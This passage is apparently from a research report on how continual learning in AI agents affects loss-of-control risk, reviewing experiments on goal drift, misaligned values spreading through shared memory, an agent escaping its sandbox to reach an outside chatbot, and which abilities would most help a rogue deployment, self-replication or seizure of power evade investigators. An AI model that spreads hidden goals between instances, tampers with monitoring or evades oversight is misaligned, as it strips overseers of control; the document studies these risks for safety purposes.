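In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a milder change. They trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems, then gave it a growing history of easy problems, for which the tool was a waste of money. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. Han and colleagues correctly call this a loss of alignment, meaning that the model stopped behaving as its developers intended. But the model lost a work habit, and it is a stretch to call that a change of values.

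An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from a history it didn't create. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models trading in a simulated stock market mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But they often drifted when continuing from a weaker agent's record, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. Handing an old model's notes to its replacement could therefore cause the new model to drift.

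Experiments have shown that saved experience can change behaviour, sometimes for the worse. They haven't shown an agent acquiring a lasting aim that it would pursue even when rewards favoured other behaviour. The service agent may only have misunderstood its job. Such a mistake could lose a company a lot of money, but a planned seizure of power requires a lasting aim.

### Conclusions that an agent saves

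In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd argues that new beliefs can change an agent's values in practice even if the wording of those values stays the same, because beliefs determine how the values apply. An agent with memory keeps the new beliefs it considers important, which are mostly those that affect how it acts.

Most such beliefs are harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But suppose an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it saves that conclusion, it will apply its values very differently from then on. Herd compares this to a child who finds out where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian. Such a change would be hard to prevent, because the agent stores these beliefs in the same way as useful ones.

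Herd's later essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), explains why an agent might question its goals. A careful agent often checks why it is doing a subtask, to avoid wasted work. It traces the subtask back to the user's request, and may then ask why it follows users' requests. It might conclude that its goal is simply to follow instructions, or that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment that tested this directly.

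One objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes this objection seriously but lists several occasions that could prompt an agent to question its goals. Honesty and helpfulness may conflict, or the agent may face a situation its instructions don't cover. Developers may also ask for reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them.

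The post predicts that reflection could lead to what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, some people start from ordinary morality and become utilitarians, who care mainly about total welfare. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone.

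Three experiments from 2026 let agents rewrite statements of their own values, and none produced anything so dramatic. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put 25 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world with little water. Each agent had a profile of its values and moral limits, which it could revise after reflecting on its memories. In three short runs, only one to five of the 25 agents changed their profiles. In nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, of which 27 were about not deceiving themselves. One agent with a ruthless persona promised not to "use spiritual language to mask the will to power". The instructions asked agents to compare their old and new profiles, which may have encouraged this self-examination, and a revised profile doesn't prove that behaviour changed.

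*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. No model developed a stated value that favoured deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm, and every model endorsed honesty, curiosity and clarity in most of its runs. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents on programming tasks could revise their values and carry the changes forward. On a preliminary reading, their value statements became longer and more specific to the task, roughly the opposite of what value systematization predicts.

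This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent with a programming task has little reason to think about ethics, and the models had all been trained to speak well of honesty. Researchers have seen agents reflect on their values and save revised versions, but the claim that this would lead a capable agent to a dangerous goal is still conjecture.

### Values that pass between instances

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2025) describes how values might spread between AI instances that share a memory. Suppose an instance occasionally develops unusual values. If it wants long-term influence, it has a strong reason to make later instances want the same thing, because they could help, whereas an instance that happens to like tidy code has no strong reason to pass that preference on. Influence-seeking values are therefore the most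 likely to end up in the shared memory, and many of them are dangerous.

Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It occasionally leaves notes that people can't read to make later instances care more about the issue. The notes build up until this concern is strong enough to motivate taking over the company. Mallen called the risk speculative at the time because there were no clear examples.

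*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether a bad goal can pass from one instance to the next through memory. The first agent got the goal from its instructions but lacked the means to act on it. The second agent had normal instructions, an unrelated task and the first agent's memory. The researchers counted the goal as passed on if the first agent recorded it and the second carried it out.

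In one of the 20 scenarios, a bank's agent handles an innocent customer whose account has been flagged for fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro never froze the account in eight runs with normal instructions throughout, but it froze the account in seven when it inherited memory from an agent with the bad goal.

| First agent's instructions | Runs in which the second agent carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| State the bad goal explicitly | 58% |
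| Describe only what the agent cares about | 18% |
| Normal | 0% |

The rates for explicit goals ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the eight cases where the memory kept growing, the note was still about as effective after 100 unrelated sessions. It stopped working in the other three, which were the most harmful, in one case because a later session had labelled it a rogue instruction. Weaker models could also pass goals to stronger ones.

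These results show that the channel can transmit harmful content if any enters it. They don't show how often that would happen, because the researchers supplied the bad values and used an automated search to find instructions that produced the behaviour. It's also doubtful that the second agent adopted the goal as its own. It attempted the harmful action in 32% of runs that offered no opportunity for it, which looks more like following a note than pursuing a plan.

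Not everything that spreads stays dangerous, either. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in one agent, along with a drive to pass them on. If a carrier converts each agent it meets with probability *p*, the belief spreads when carriers meet more than 1/*p* others on average, or more than six if the chance is one in six. Belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for whales spread more easily.

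The message often changed as it spread. One about American dominance became a remark that the agents depended on Linux computers, and kept spreading in that form. A short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Their results support Mallen's idea that shared memory favours whatever causes its own copying, but the content that survives may be harmless.

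Behaviour can also spread by example. Han and colleagues had eight agents choose repeatedly whether to collude, with a shared history of everyone's choices and rewards. Early successes led more agents to join in when collusion needed only two or four participants, but early failures discouraged them when it needed six or eight.

The worst case combines all three routes. A job rewards a narrow kind of bad behaviour, reflection turns it into a general aim, and shared memory passes it to every instance. Nobody has observed that whole sequence, or an influence-seeking value that arose by itself and then spread. OpenAI's agents did pass assignments between instances for weeks through the message board they built, but those assignments grew out of tasks people had set.

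### Why a test before release says less

Testing a frozen model makes sense because users get the same model that the testers examined. A system that learns after release moves away from the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators ask. After release, users complain about its refusals, and most of them are security professionals or developers with legitimate work. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will refuse less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

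The Oxford researchers limit this concern to weight changes, arguing that anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory. But the service agent that Shao and colleagues studied had fixed weights, and it would have passed a test at round 50 and failed one at round 60. So testing the model alone can mislead even when only the notes change.

Testers could give the model a made-up memory before release. Mallen doubts this would be enough, even if the memory were as large as a real one. In a real memory, each note affects what the agent does next, which affects the next note, and so on for months. Testers can't easily reproduce a history like that in advance.

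Shared memory also makes rare behaviour more important. Suppose a model writes a dangerous note in one session out of 10,000, and testers run 1,000 sessions. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no such notes (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The behaviour would stay rare after release if the model had no memory, but with shared memory and a million sessions a day, instances would write about 100 such notes daily, and any other instance might read them.

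Retesting periodically would help, but it costs money that companies may prefer to spend on testing their next model. The system might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The Oxford researchers suggest limiting how far a system may drift before it needs a new evaluation, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned.

Other safeguards depend on the same assumption. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote from a 2025 research conference, points out that many alignment techniques were designed for a single, static model. Some laws have a similar problem. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if the model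 gains abilities in use. Each user could also end up with a different version of the model, and most users know much less than the developer about how to test it.

### Relearning what developers removed

Developers can filter dangerous subjects, such as how to make certain weapons, out of a model's training data. A frozen model may still come across this material after release, but it can use only what fits in its context window. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that keeps learning might eventually absorb everything its developers left out.

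A company could also filter what the agent learns in use, but someone could get around the filter by supplying the material over many sessions in small pieces that each look innocent. That is harder to catch than a complete set of training examples, which the company can check all at once. The agent might also learn about the systems that monitor it, if it can access descriptions of them.

The loss of protection would probably depend on how the agent learns. If Byrnes is right, an agent can pick up a missing procedure from notes much more easily than a whole missing field, so filtering out the field might still work against an agent that learns only through text. Nobody seems to have tested this with a capable agent over months of use.

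### Bounded, readable and shared updates

All these problems are worse for some kinds of update than for others. Updates are bounded if there is a limit to how far they can take a system from the version that testers examined. They are readable if people can see what has changed, and shared if they reach many instances. Each of these is a matter of degree. A page of notes that one agent keeps about one client is bounded, readable and not shared. Daily retraining of the weights behind every instance, with no limit on the total change, is unbounded, unreadable and shared.

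Readable updates have some advantages over no updates. A monitor that can read an agent's memory can see what the agent knows and plans to do later, as well as what it is thinking now. One reader of the post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be a more reliable sign of its values than what it tells people. An agent with good records can also explain its past actions better, if it is honest.

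Developers can also correct some mistakes faster. If an agent misunderstands a new situation, its developer can change the relevant note that day instead of waiting for the next model. Mallen adds that a system that was safe at the start can return to its original state, so a company can delete the memory at regular intervals or keep separate memories for different groups of instances. Deleting the memory also removes anything useful the agent had learned.

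A reset has to cover everything that changed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rewrote an agent's description of itself so that it became decisive instead of cautious, and let it build up memories in that role. On a scale of decisiveness, its score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original description but keeping the memories brought the score down only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

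*(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68*

This experiment used only five test tasks and one older model, but it illustrates how a company could restore the most visible part and wrongly think it had finished.

People may read a note without recognising it as dangerous. Das and colleagues found that screening notes, or even removing the memory tool, reduced the spread of bad goals but didn't stop it. Readable files are also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, it can pass all of it to a new agent elsewhere without stealing any weights.

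### Which abilities can stay readable

The four abilities differ in how much of each a developer could provide as text or code. The judgements in the table are based on how the abilities work, not on a study.

| Ability | Can it be readable? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Yes, as notes and logs | Very little, apart from some speed |
| Persistent knowledge | Only by imitation, with a handbook loaded into every session | Knowledge too large for the context window, and whole fields of new concepts |
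| Skill acquisition | Partly, as skill files and saved programs | Judgement that nobody can put into words |
| Adaptation to opponents | Largely, as records of what each side has tried | New methods that depend on skills the model lacks |

Agents with readable updates may be good enough for most office work, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will probably not offer agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public. That could change if such agents were much more capable, especially once anyone could download one. The post suggests that companies might keep these agents mostly in-house for the hardest research and release tested snapshots to everyone else. The systems that are hardest to test would then be working inside AI companies, where a rogue deployment could start.

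## Which ability would raise risk most if it arrived alone

Improving an ability that a scenario needs would add little risk if AI systems already have plenty of it. Durable memory could be an example, since four of the six scenarios in the requirements table need it but agents can already save files. To find which ability would add the most risk, we can imagine improving one ability greatly while everything else, including defenders' abilities, stays at its late 2026 level, and then estimate how much each scenario's chance of success would change.

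### If a plan needs all four abilities

Imagine a plan with four parts that fails if any part fails. Let *m*, *k*, *s* and *a* be the system's chances of getting through the parts that depend on memory, knowledge, skill acquisition and adaptation. If the parts are independent, then:

*chance of success = m × k × s × a*

Suppose, for illustration, that the four chances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The plan then has a 0.0315 chance of success, or about 3%. Perfect memory raises this only to 0.035. Increasing adaptation from 0.1 to 0.5 raises it to 0.1575, five times the original chance.

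That comparison gave adaptation a gain of 0.4 and memory a gain of only 0.1, which was all it had left. Adaptation still raises the plan's chance more if both improve by 0.1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the plan's chance to 0.063. The chance is a product, so it grows in the same proportion as the factor that improves, and the same improvement therefore helps most for the weakest ability.

Engineers use this reasoning for machines that stop when any one part breaks. Their measure, Birnbaum importance, is the rate at which the machine's reliability rises with one part's reliability. Here it is *m × k × s* = 0.315 for adaptation and *k × s × a* = 0.035 for memory. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) works through a three-part machine with a total reliability of about 0.90 and finds that the least reliable part matters most.

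The rule covers only the abilities that the scenario needs. AI research doesn't need adaptation, so the product excludes it, and skill acquisition becomes the scarcest of the remaining three abilities.

### If one ability can replace another

Now suppose the system can get through the contested part of its plan by skill instead of adaptation. It might practise breaking into networks until it is so good that the defenders' responses hardly matter. If it uses whichever ability gives it the better chance, then:

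*chance of success = m × k × s × (the larger of s and a)*

With the same numbers, the chance is already 0.1575. Raising adaptation from 0.1 to 0.5 adds nothing, because skill was already providing 0.5.

| Change | Plan needs all four | Skill can replace adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0315 | 0.1575 |
| Perfect memory | 0.035 | 0.175 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Perfect skill acquisition | 0.063 | 0.63 |
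| Adaptation raised to 0.5 | 0.1575 | 0.1575 |
| Perfect adaptation | 0.315 | 0.315 |

Skill acquisition has moved to first place because it now helps with two parts of the plan.

The result is less extreme if the system can try both abilities and needs only one of them to work. If they fail independently, its chance of success in the contested part is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55. Raising adaptation to 0.5 then increases the whole plan's chance by about a third, from 0.173 to 0.236. The stronger ability matters more here, because adding 0.1 to skill raises the chance in the contested part by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to adaptation raises it by 0.05. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) proves that, for machines in general, unreliable parts matter most when every part has to work, and reliable parts matter most when one can back up another.

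The ranking therefore depends on whether other methods can substitute for learning during use. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a post on Patel's website, describes AI companies' bet that practice on millions of checkable tasks will give models general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. If that works, it could make up for much of what models don't learn during use, and a large improvement in adaptation might add little. But adaptation remains the weak point if those skills don't carry over to opponents who respond to what the model does.

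The dispute about notes also affects which ability matters most. If good notes can replace absorbed knowledge, the knowledge part of the plan has a chance of 0.9 instead of 0.7. Perfect memory then raises the plan's chance to 0.05, while perfect knowledge raises it only to 0.045. In the original calculation, perfect knowledge raised it more than perfect memory did. Byrnes would reject replacing knowledge with notes for any plan that depends on a whole field of new concepts, but he might accept it for a plan that depends on a client's accounts.

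A more basic weakness of the model is that the abilities aren't independent. Better memory, for instance, would probably raise *a* as well as *m*. Research on loss of control doesn't yet offer a better model. Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation that their review assesses each property separately and doesn't model how they contribute together.

### The best case for each ability

Durable memory seems closest to arriving. Mowshowitz and Ball both thought that notes and context could soon provide much of what people want from continual learning. Several researchers surveyed a small group of AI safety colleagues for the series that Subramani introduced in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, and one respondent said that AI companies' own agents may already share a lot through codebases and skill files. But if durable memory has mostly arrived, the rest of it would add less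 risk.

The stronger argument for memory is that it could change what a system tries to do. Mallen thinks influence-seeking values could build up in a shared memory, and Herd thinks saved beliefs could change how an agent applies its values.

The product above assumes a system that is already trying, so it leaves out any effect an ability has on how often systems try. Perfect memory multiplies the chance of success by only 1.11, while raising adaptation to 0.5 multiplies it by five. But if memory also made attempts more than 4.5 times as common, it would raise total risk more than adaptation would. Nobody knows whether memory would make attempts that much more common. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected agents that keep learning to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected such reflection to cause significant drift in early transformative systems.

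The case for persistent knowledge is that it weakens training data filtering as a safeguard. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites research that found filtering to be the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. That defence may not last once the weights change. In October 2026, AISI tested filtering on downloadable models that work with proteins and found it effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

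A model might also absorb dangerous knowledge without anyone intending it. In another version of its coding-assistant example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines the assistant talking with security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and gradually learning more about exploiting them. This hypothetical assistant would have to learn from its users by changing its weights.

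One respondent to the survey objected that filtering already matters less for agents that can search the web. That seems right for single facts and procedures, but less convincing for a whole field a model has never learned.

The case for skill acquisition is strongest when a system directs its own practice, because it would no longer depend on its developer to choose which skills it learns. Nesov argued that shallow learning on the job would add little danger, but he made an exception for such systems. Some safety researchers also expect agents to learn from experience how to make agents learn better. That might be the most dangerous development, but it would also improve memory, knowledge and adaptation, so skill acquisition wouldn't have arrived alone. Self-directed practice would also mainly improve skills whose results can be checked, and models already have many of those.

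The argument for adaptation is that operations tend to fail when people respond to them. METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't protect it from a determined investigation. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) observes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, an agent used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after another two and a half hours.

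Rein concludes that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as critical security systems, because those tools help only if an agent can't tamper with them. The claim that adaptation would therefore raise risk more than the other abilities is this report's inference, not Rein's. An agent that could work out how earlier agents were caught and change its methods accordingly would remove a weakness that people currently rely on.

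The main objection is that defenders could use the same ability. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders were cheap and sometimes stopped the attacker completely. If a company's monitors became as adaptable as the agents they watch, the chance of a successful rogue deployment might hardly change. Assuming that defenders stay the same makes the abilities easier to compare, but it probably exaggerates how much adaptation would raise the risk in practice.

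### Lists of what AI systems still lack

No published ranking of these four abilities by danger has turned up. The nearest thing to one is a list of obstacles to automating office and research work. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, used interviews, a literature review and a workshop at AISI to identify eight indicators of progress against the limitations of AI systems as of September 2025. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises them under six headings:

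- performance on tasks whose results are hard to check
- performance on tasks that take people a long time
- performance in complex environments, where plans meet unexpected obstacles
- reliability
- adaptability, which includes learning on the job
- original insight

On AISI's list, durable memory would help most with long tasks, while knowledge and skill acquisition belong mainly under adaptability. Adaptation to opponents has no heading of its own. The closest is performance in complex environments, for which AISI gives the example of a vending machine that Claude ran without making a profit, but running it wasn't a contest with investigators. The omission makes sense because the list is about automating most cognitive labour, which rarely involves evading investigators. A system could therefore make good progress on the whole list and still be poor at evading them, or the reverse.

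The list also reflects whom Heitmann and colleagues interviewed, mostly people who think that larger versions of today's language models could be enough for general intelligence. Even so, some thought it would be impossible without continual learning. AISI concluded that reliable automation would need further advances in every area, a conclusion closer to the product model than to the version with substitutes. The heading on original insight is the most outdated, given what AI systems have since done in mathematics.

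For adaptability, AISI suggested watching for models that can change their own weights in response to new information, especially outside the laboratory. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November paper with the same title by Jiajun Fan and others. They gave a model a deliberately broken version of itself, and it had to work out which of its 27 billion weights to change. Larger models repaired themselves better. Downes thinks the paper could prove to be a major turning point. The work fits AISI's description, but repairing deliberate damage is a more limited task than finding out which skill is missing and learning it.

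Other lists of capabilities help less with the ranking. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, from October 2025, scored models on ten capabilities and named visual processing and continual learning as the hardest remaining, but it gave all ten equal weight. The OECD combines knowledge, learning and memory in one of its nine scales, so its indicators can't show which of the three matters most.

Lists of dangerous capabilities also differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the lists that accompany two leading definitions of loss of control, from the EU's Code of Practice and the *International AI Safety Report*. Both include deception, AI research, awareness of one's own situation, and self-replication and adaptation. Only the *Safety Report*'s list includes persuasion, hacking and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. Theory of mind seems closely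 related to guessing an investigator's next move.

Experts' opinions don't settle which ability would raise risk most on its own. The survey questions were about continual learning as a whole, and the results include only nine people's answers. On 15 of the 18 numerical questions, some respondents answered above the midpoint and others below it, and the answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points.

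### A ranking for each scenario

The order in the table is a judgement made here, based on where each scenario seems to get stuck at present.

| Scenario | Order, largest effect first | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment inside an AI company | Adaptation, memory, knowledge, skill | If staff seldom investigate, memory comes first |
| Agents that copy themselves and earn money | Adaptation, skill, memory, knowledge | If the model starts with enough different methods, memory comes first |
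| AI research beyond human direction | Skill, knowledge, memory, adaptation | If new releases supply the missing skills, memory comes first |
| Planned seizure of power | Adaptation, memory, skill, knowledge | If shared memory makes dangerous aims much more common, memory comes first |
| People using AI for a weapon or an attack | Knowledge, skill, memory, adaptation | If attackers can already supply the missing knowledge, skill comes first |
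| Gradual loss of human influence | Skill, knowledge, memory, adaptation | If notes can carry most of what a job requires, memory comes first |

Memory doesn't come first in any row, but changing one judgement would put it first in five of the six. Its low rank depends on the judgement that agents' records are already fairly good. The experiments on summaries give some reason to doubt this, because agents often lost instructions about what to leave alone. A rogue deployment that forgot which servers to avoid could fail before it had any opponent to adapt to. If the true value of *m* in that scenario were 0.3 instead of 0.9, perfect memory would more than triple the chance of success. Adaptation, with *a* at 0.1, would still come first, but by a much smaller margin.

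For agents that copy themselves, which ability raises risk most depends mainly on how many different methods the model starts with. A model with many mostly needs a list of those it has used, while adaptation matters far more for a model with only a few.

The judgement is most uncertain for a planned seizure of power, because nobody has shown that agents have lasting aims of their own. If the lack of such aims is what prevents this scenario, making agents better at dealing with opponents would add little risk, since no agent would be planning a seizure. Memory would then raise risk most, provided that aims can form and spread through it.

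In AI research, new models may supply skills faster than any deployed model could learn them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If ordinary releases are bringing automated research this close, self-directed skill acquisition may add less risk than its first-place ranking suggests, and good records of past experiments may add more. Under Byrnes's argument, knowledge would rank first instead if new concepts accumulated faster than developers could train new models on them.

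For people who use AI for an attack, improving the model's memory or adaptation would mostly save work. The ability to gain new knowledge would raise risk most, because filtering dangerous information out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain once someone has downloaded a model. This ability would matter much less to a group that could do its own fine-tuning. Such a group would gain more from a model that could learn to build a weapon nobody has made before.

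Gradual loss of influence is the scenario where usefulness and danger are hardest to separate. One survey respondent thought continual learning would greatly speed up public adoption of AI, making a pause politically harder and AI companies more profitable. Skill acquisition would raise the risk most here, because Patel's editors became valuable by improving at the job, and an AI that did the same could take over work that people still do. But much office work may depend less on improving than on knowing details such as what the company agreed with a customer last spring. Well-kept notes might be enough for an AI to take over that work.

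## Whether gradual arrival still permits a sharp increase in risk

The four abilities will probably arrive at different times. Agents already keep fairly good records but are still poor at adapting to opponents, and either ability could take years to mature. Even so, the danger may not build up slowly enough to leave people time to react. Progress in an ability, its release to users, or the resulting risk can be sudden while the other two are gradual.

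Steady progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra got through in every completed run. OpenAI's models presumably passed through many stages in between, but the public saw only the releases. A company that found a much better way for models to learn might also use it in-house for a year before selling it. The risk of a rogue deployment inside the company would then rise long before customers noticed anything.

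Takeoff is the period in which AI systems become dramatically more powerful and change society. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats the speed of that change and its continuity as separate factors, so a continuous change can still take only a month.

### Four abilities arriving one at a time

In the earlier model, a plan needs all four abilities, and its chance of success is the product of four separate chances. If, for illustration, each chance starts at 0.1 and they rise to 0.9 one after another, each rise multiplies the plan's chance of success by nine. For comparison, the table also shows the plan's chance if the abilities add up instead, so that it is the average of the four.

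| Abilities that have arrived | Plan needs all four | Abilities add up | Plan needs all four: at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| One | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Two | 0.0081 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Three | 0.0729 | 0.7 | Over 99.9% |
| Four | 0.6561 | 0.9 | Over 99.9% |

If the plan requires all four abilities, the last one to arrive accounts for about 89% of the total increase in risk, whichever ability it is. If their contributions add together instead, each ability accounts for a quarter of the increase.

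None of this requires sudden progress. If the last ability climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over eight years, the plan's chance of success rises by 0.0729 a year, so the first of those years adds as much as all the earlier progress combined. The chance also rises steeply if all four abilities improve together. If each starts at 0.1 and gains 0.1 a year, the chance is 0.0625 after four years and 0.6561 after eight, so about 90% of the increase comes in the second four years.

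But with 100 independent attempts (last column), the chance that at least one succeeds rises mostly when the second and third abilities arrive, and the fourth adds almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent, because copies with the same weights tend to fail in the same way, so the real chance probably lies between the figures for one attempt and for 100. Still, precautions that start only when the final ability arrives may come too late.

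### Which scenarios multiply and which add

A planned seizure of power probably comes closest to the case where the factors multiply and the system gets only one attempt. Its stages depend on one another, and a system whose plan is discovered may not get a second try. A rogue deployment that has to last is similar, but it mainly needs memory and adaptation. With only those two factors, the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and then to 0.81, so whichever arrives second accounts for 90% of the increase.

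Agents that copy themselves get many attempts, and so do people who use AI for attacks. If attackers make up for what the model lacks by keeping the notes and changing the plan themselves, two of the factors are already high, and any improvement in the model's knowledge or skill raises the risk right away. The risk from misuse should therefore rise earlier and more evenly than the risk from AI acting alone.

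Gradual loss of human influence looks more like the sum of many separate changes. An employer might hand over a job only when AI can do every part of it, which would be sudden for the people in that job. But different jobs require different abilities, so these changes would come at different times and the overall loss of influence would grow fairly smoothly.

AI research draws on several abilities, so better records, knowledge and skills each speed it up somewhat. Faster research then improves all the abilities, including those that the other scenarios require and AI systems still lack.

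### Pooling what many copies learn

Pooling means combining what many instances learn so that every instance has it. People can't do this, since a surgeon's thirty years of practice don't transfer to a new surgeon. In his June 2025 essay, Patel imagined copies of one model doing different jobs and merging what they learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought this AI might become a superintelligence quite quickly without any new algorithms, and called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

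Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance per month of meeting some useful lesson. One copy would wait 1,000 months on average, or about 83 years. The chance that at least one of 1,000 copies meets it this month is:

*1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

If copies pool what they learn, a lesson learned by one could reach every copy the following month. Pooling would also undermine the assumption that abilities arrive one at a time, because the same channel could carry facts, procedures and warnings about what investigators have started to check.

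However, each additional copy adds less. Ten thousand copies would almost certainly find the same lesson, so the extra nine thousand raise the chance of finding it by only 37 percentage points. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, made this point about AI consultants. The first thousand would each learn a great deal on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. One reader disagreed, at least about AI research, where even the billionth copy might find something valuable. That seems possible in a field where rare discoveries matter a lot, but less likely in invoicing.

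Merging what different agents learn is another difficulty. Patel describes the AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on them in batches. Sharing text files is easy, but putting lessons into weights is harder. In the July 2026 comparison of methods, which covered three subjects, a model often lost what it had gained in one subject after training on the next. A model learning from agents across the economy would have to retain many more subjects. Greenblatt, replying to Patel, added that superintelligence might not follow so rapidly if efficient learning turns out to need a lot of computing power.

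Running more copies of an AI also can't shorten a wait. A thousand agents can negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once, but none of them will know by Friday whether a supplier renews its contract next year. Reed (2026) builds on this point in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI systems improving themselves inside a datacentre would get better at tests without getting much better at most real work, because they would have no real problems to practise on. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The internet holds plenty of advice about negotiating but few records of the steps in an actual negotiation. Simulation can't replace those records if success depends on how customers or opponents react, since those reactions don't exist until someone acts.

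Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning. Automated researchers might try to design a perfect learning algorithm and release it into the world, but they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which algorithms were better.

The argument is strong for skills such as misleading investigators but much weaker for hacking, which agents can practise in private. The ARC-AGI-3 results, most of which came after Reed's essay, also count somewhat against the argument, because models learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. Reed's conclusion is also compatible with Patel's scenario. If the missing experience can only come from wide deployment, a company with millions of agents at work and a good way to merge their lessons could get it.

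### The overhang argument

An overhang is accumulated ability that can't be used until a missing part arrives. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues that language models already have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context windows. Their weights hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and frontier models score above 90% on a test of graduate-level science where experts with doctorates score about 70%. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book, with every word accessible. The models lack a way to transfer knowledge from the context window to the weights. Knoche thinks general capability could rise abruptly if researchers can build one and no other major obstacle appears.

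Two designs from Google researchers suggest how such a route might work. Titans adds a memory network whose weights change while the model reads, with larger changes for unexpected material. Hope extends this by updating different parts of the model at different rates, so new information enters the fast-changing parts and can gradually reach the slower ones.

In one Hope experiment, a model had to learn to translate two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With only its context, the model forgot the first language when it started on the second, but with three levels of memory it nearly regained its score from learning one language alone.

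These were small experiments. The largest models trained from scratch had 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope. Both designs also need extra computation during use, and serving separate weights to each user adds to the cost. Knoche therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a company computes once and shares widely, and custom models for firms that can afford them.

One reader thought the real bottleneck was training data. Books and web pages contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so even a suitably designed model might never learn how to learn from experience. Developers could collect such records, but that would be expensive.

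The best evidence for an overhang is that better memory settings tripled an older model's score on ARC-AGI-3. The model already had most of the ability, and a simple change made it usable. But the Hope experiment suggests smoother progress, because retention improved with each added level of memory. Notes and skill files are also a crude version of the missing connection, so agents have already used up part of any overhang. The rest may be mainly the kind of learning that text can't convey.

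### Compressing the remaining steps

In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo accepts that early versions will be poor. He pointed out that *AI 2027* starts with a "janky" method that adds a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, and that better methods replace it around the middle of the year. He disagrees with Patel about how long the improvement will take. Once AI systems program better than any person, he expects research to speed up so much that an advance that had seemed due in 2032 would come before the end of the year in which they reached that level.

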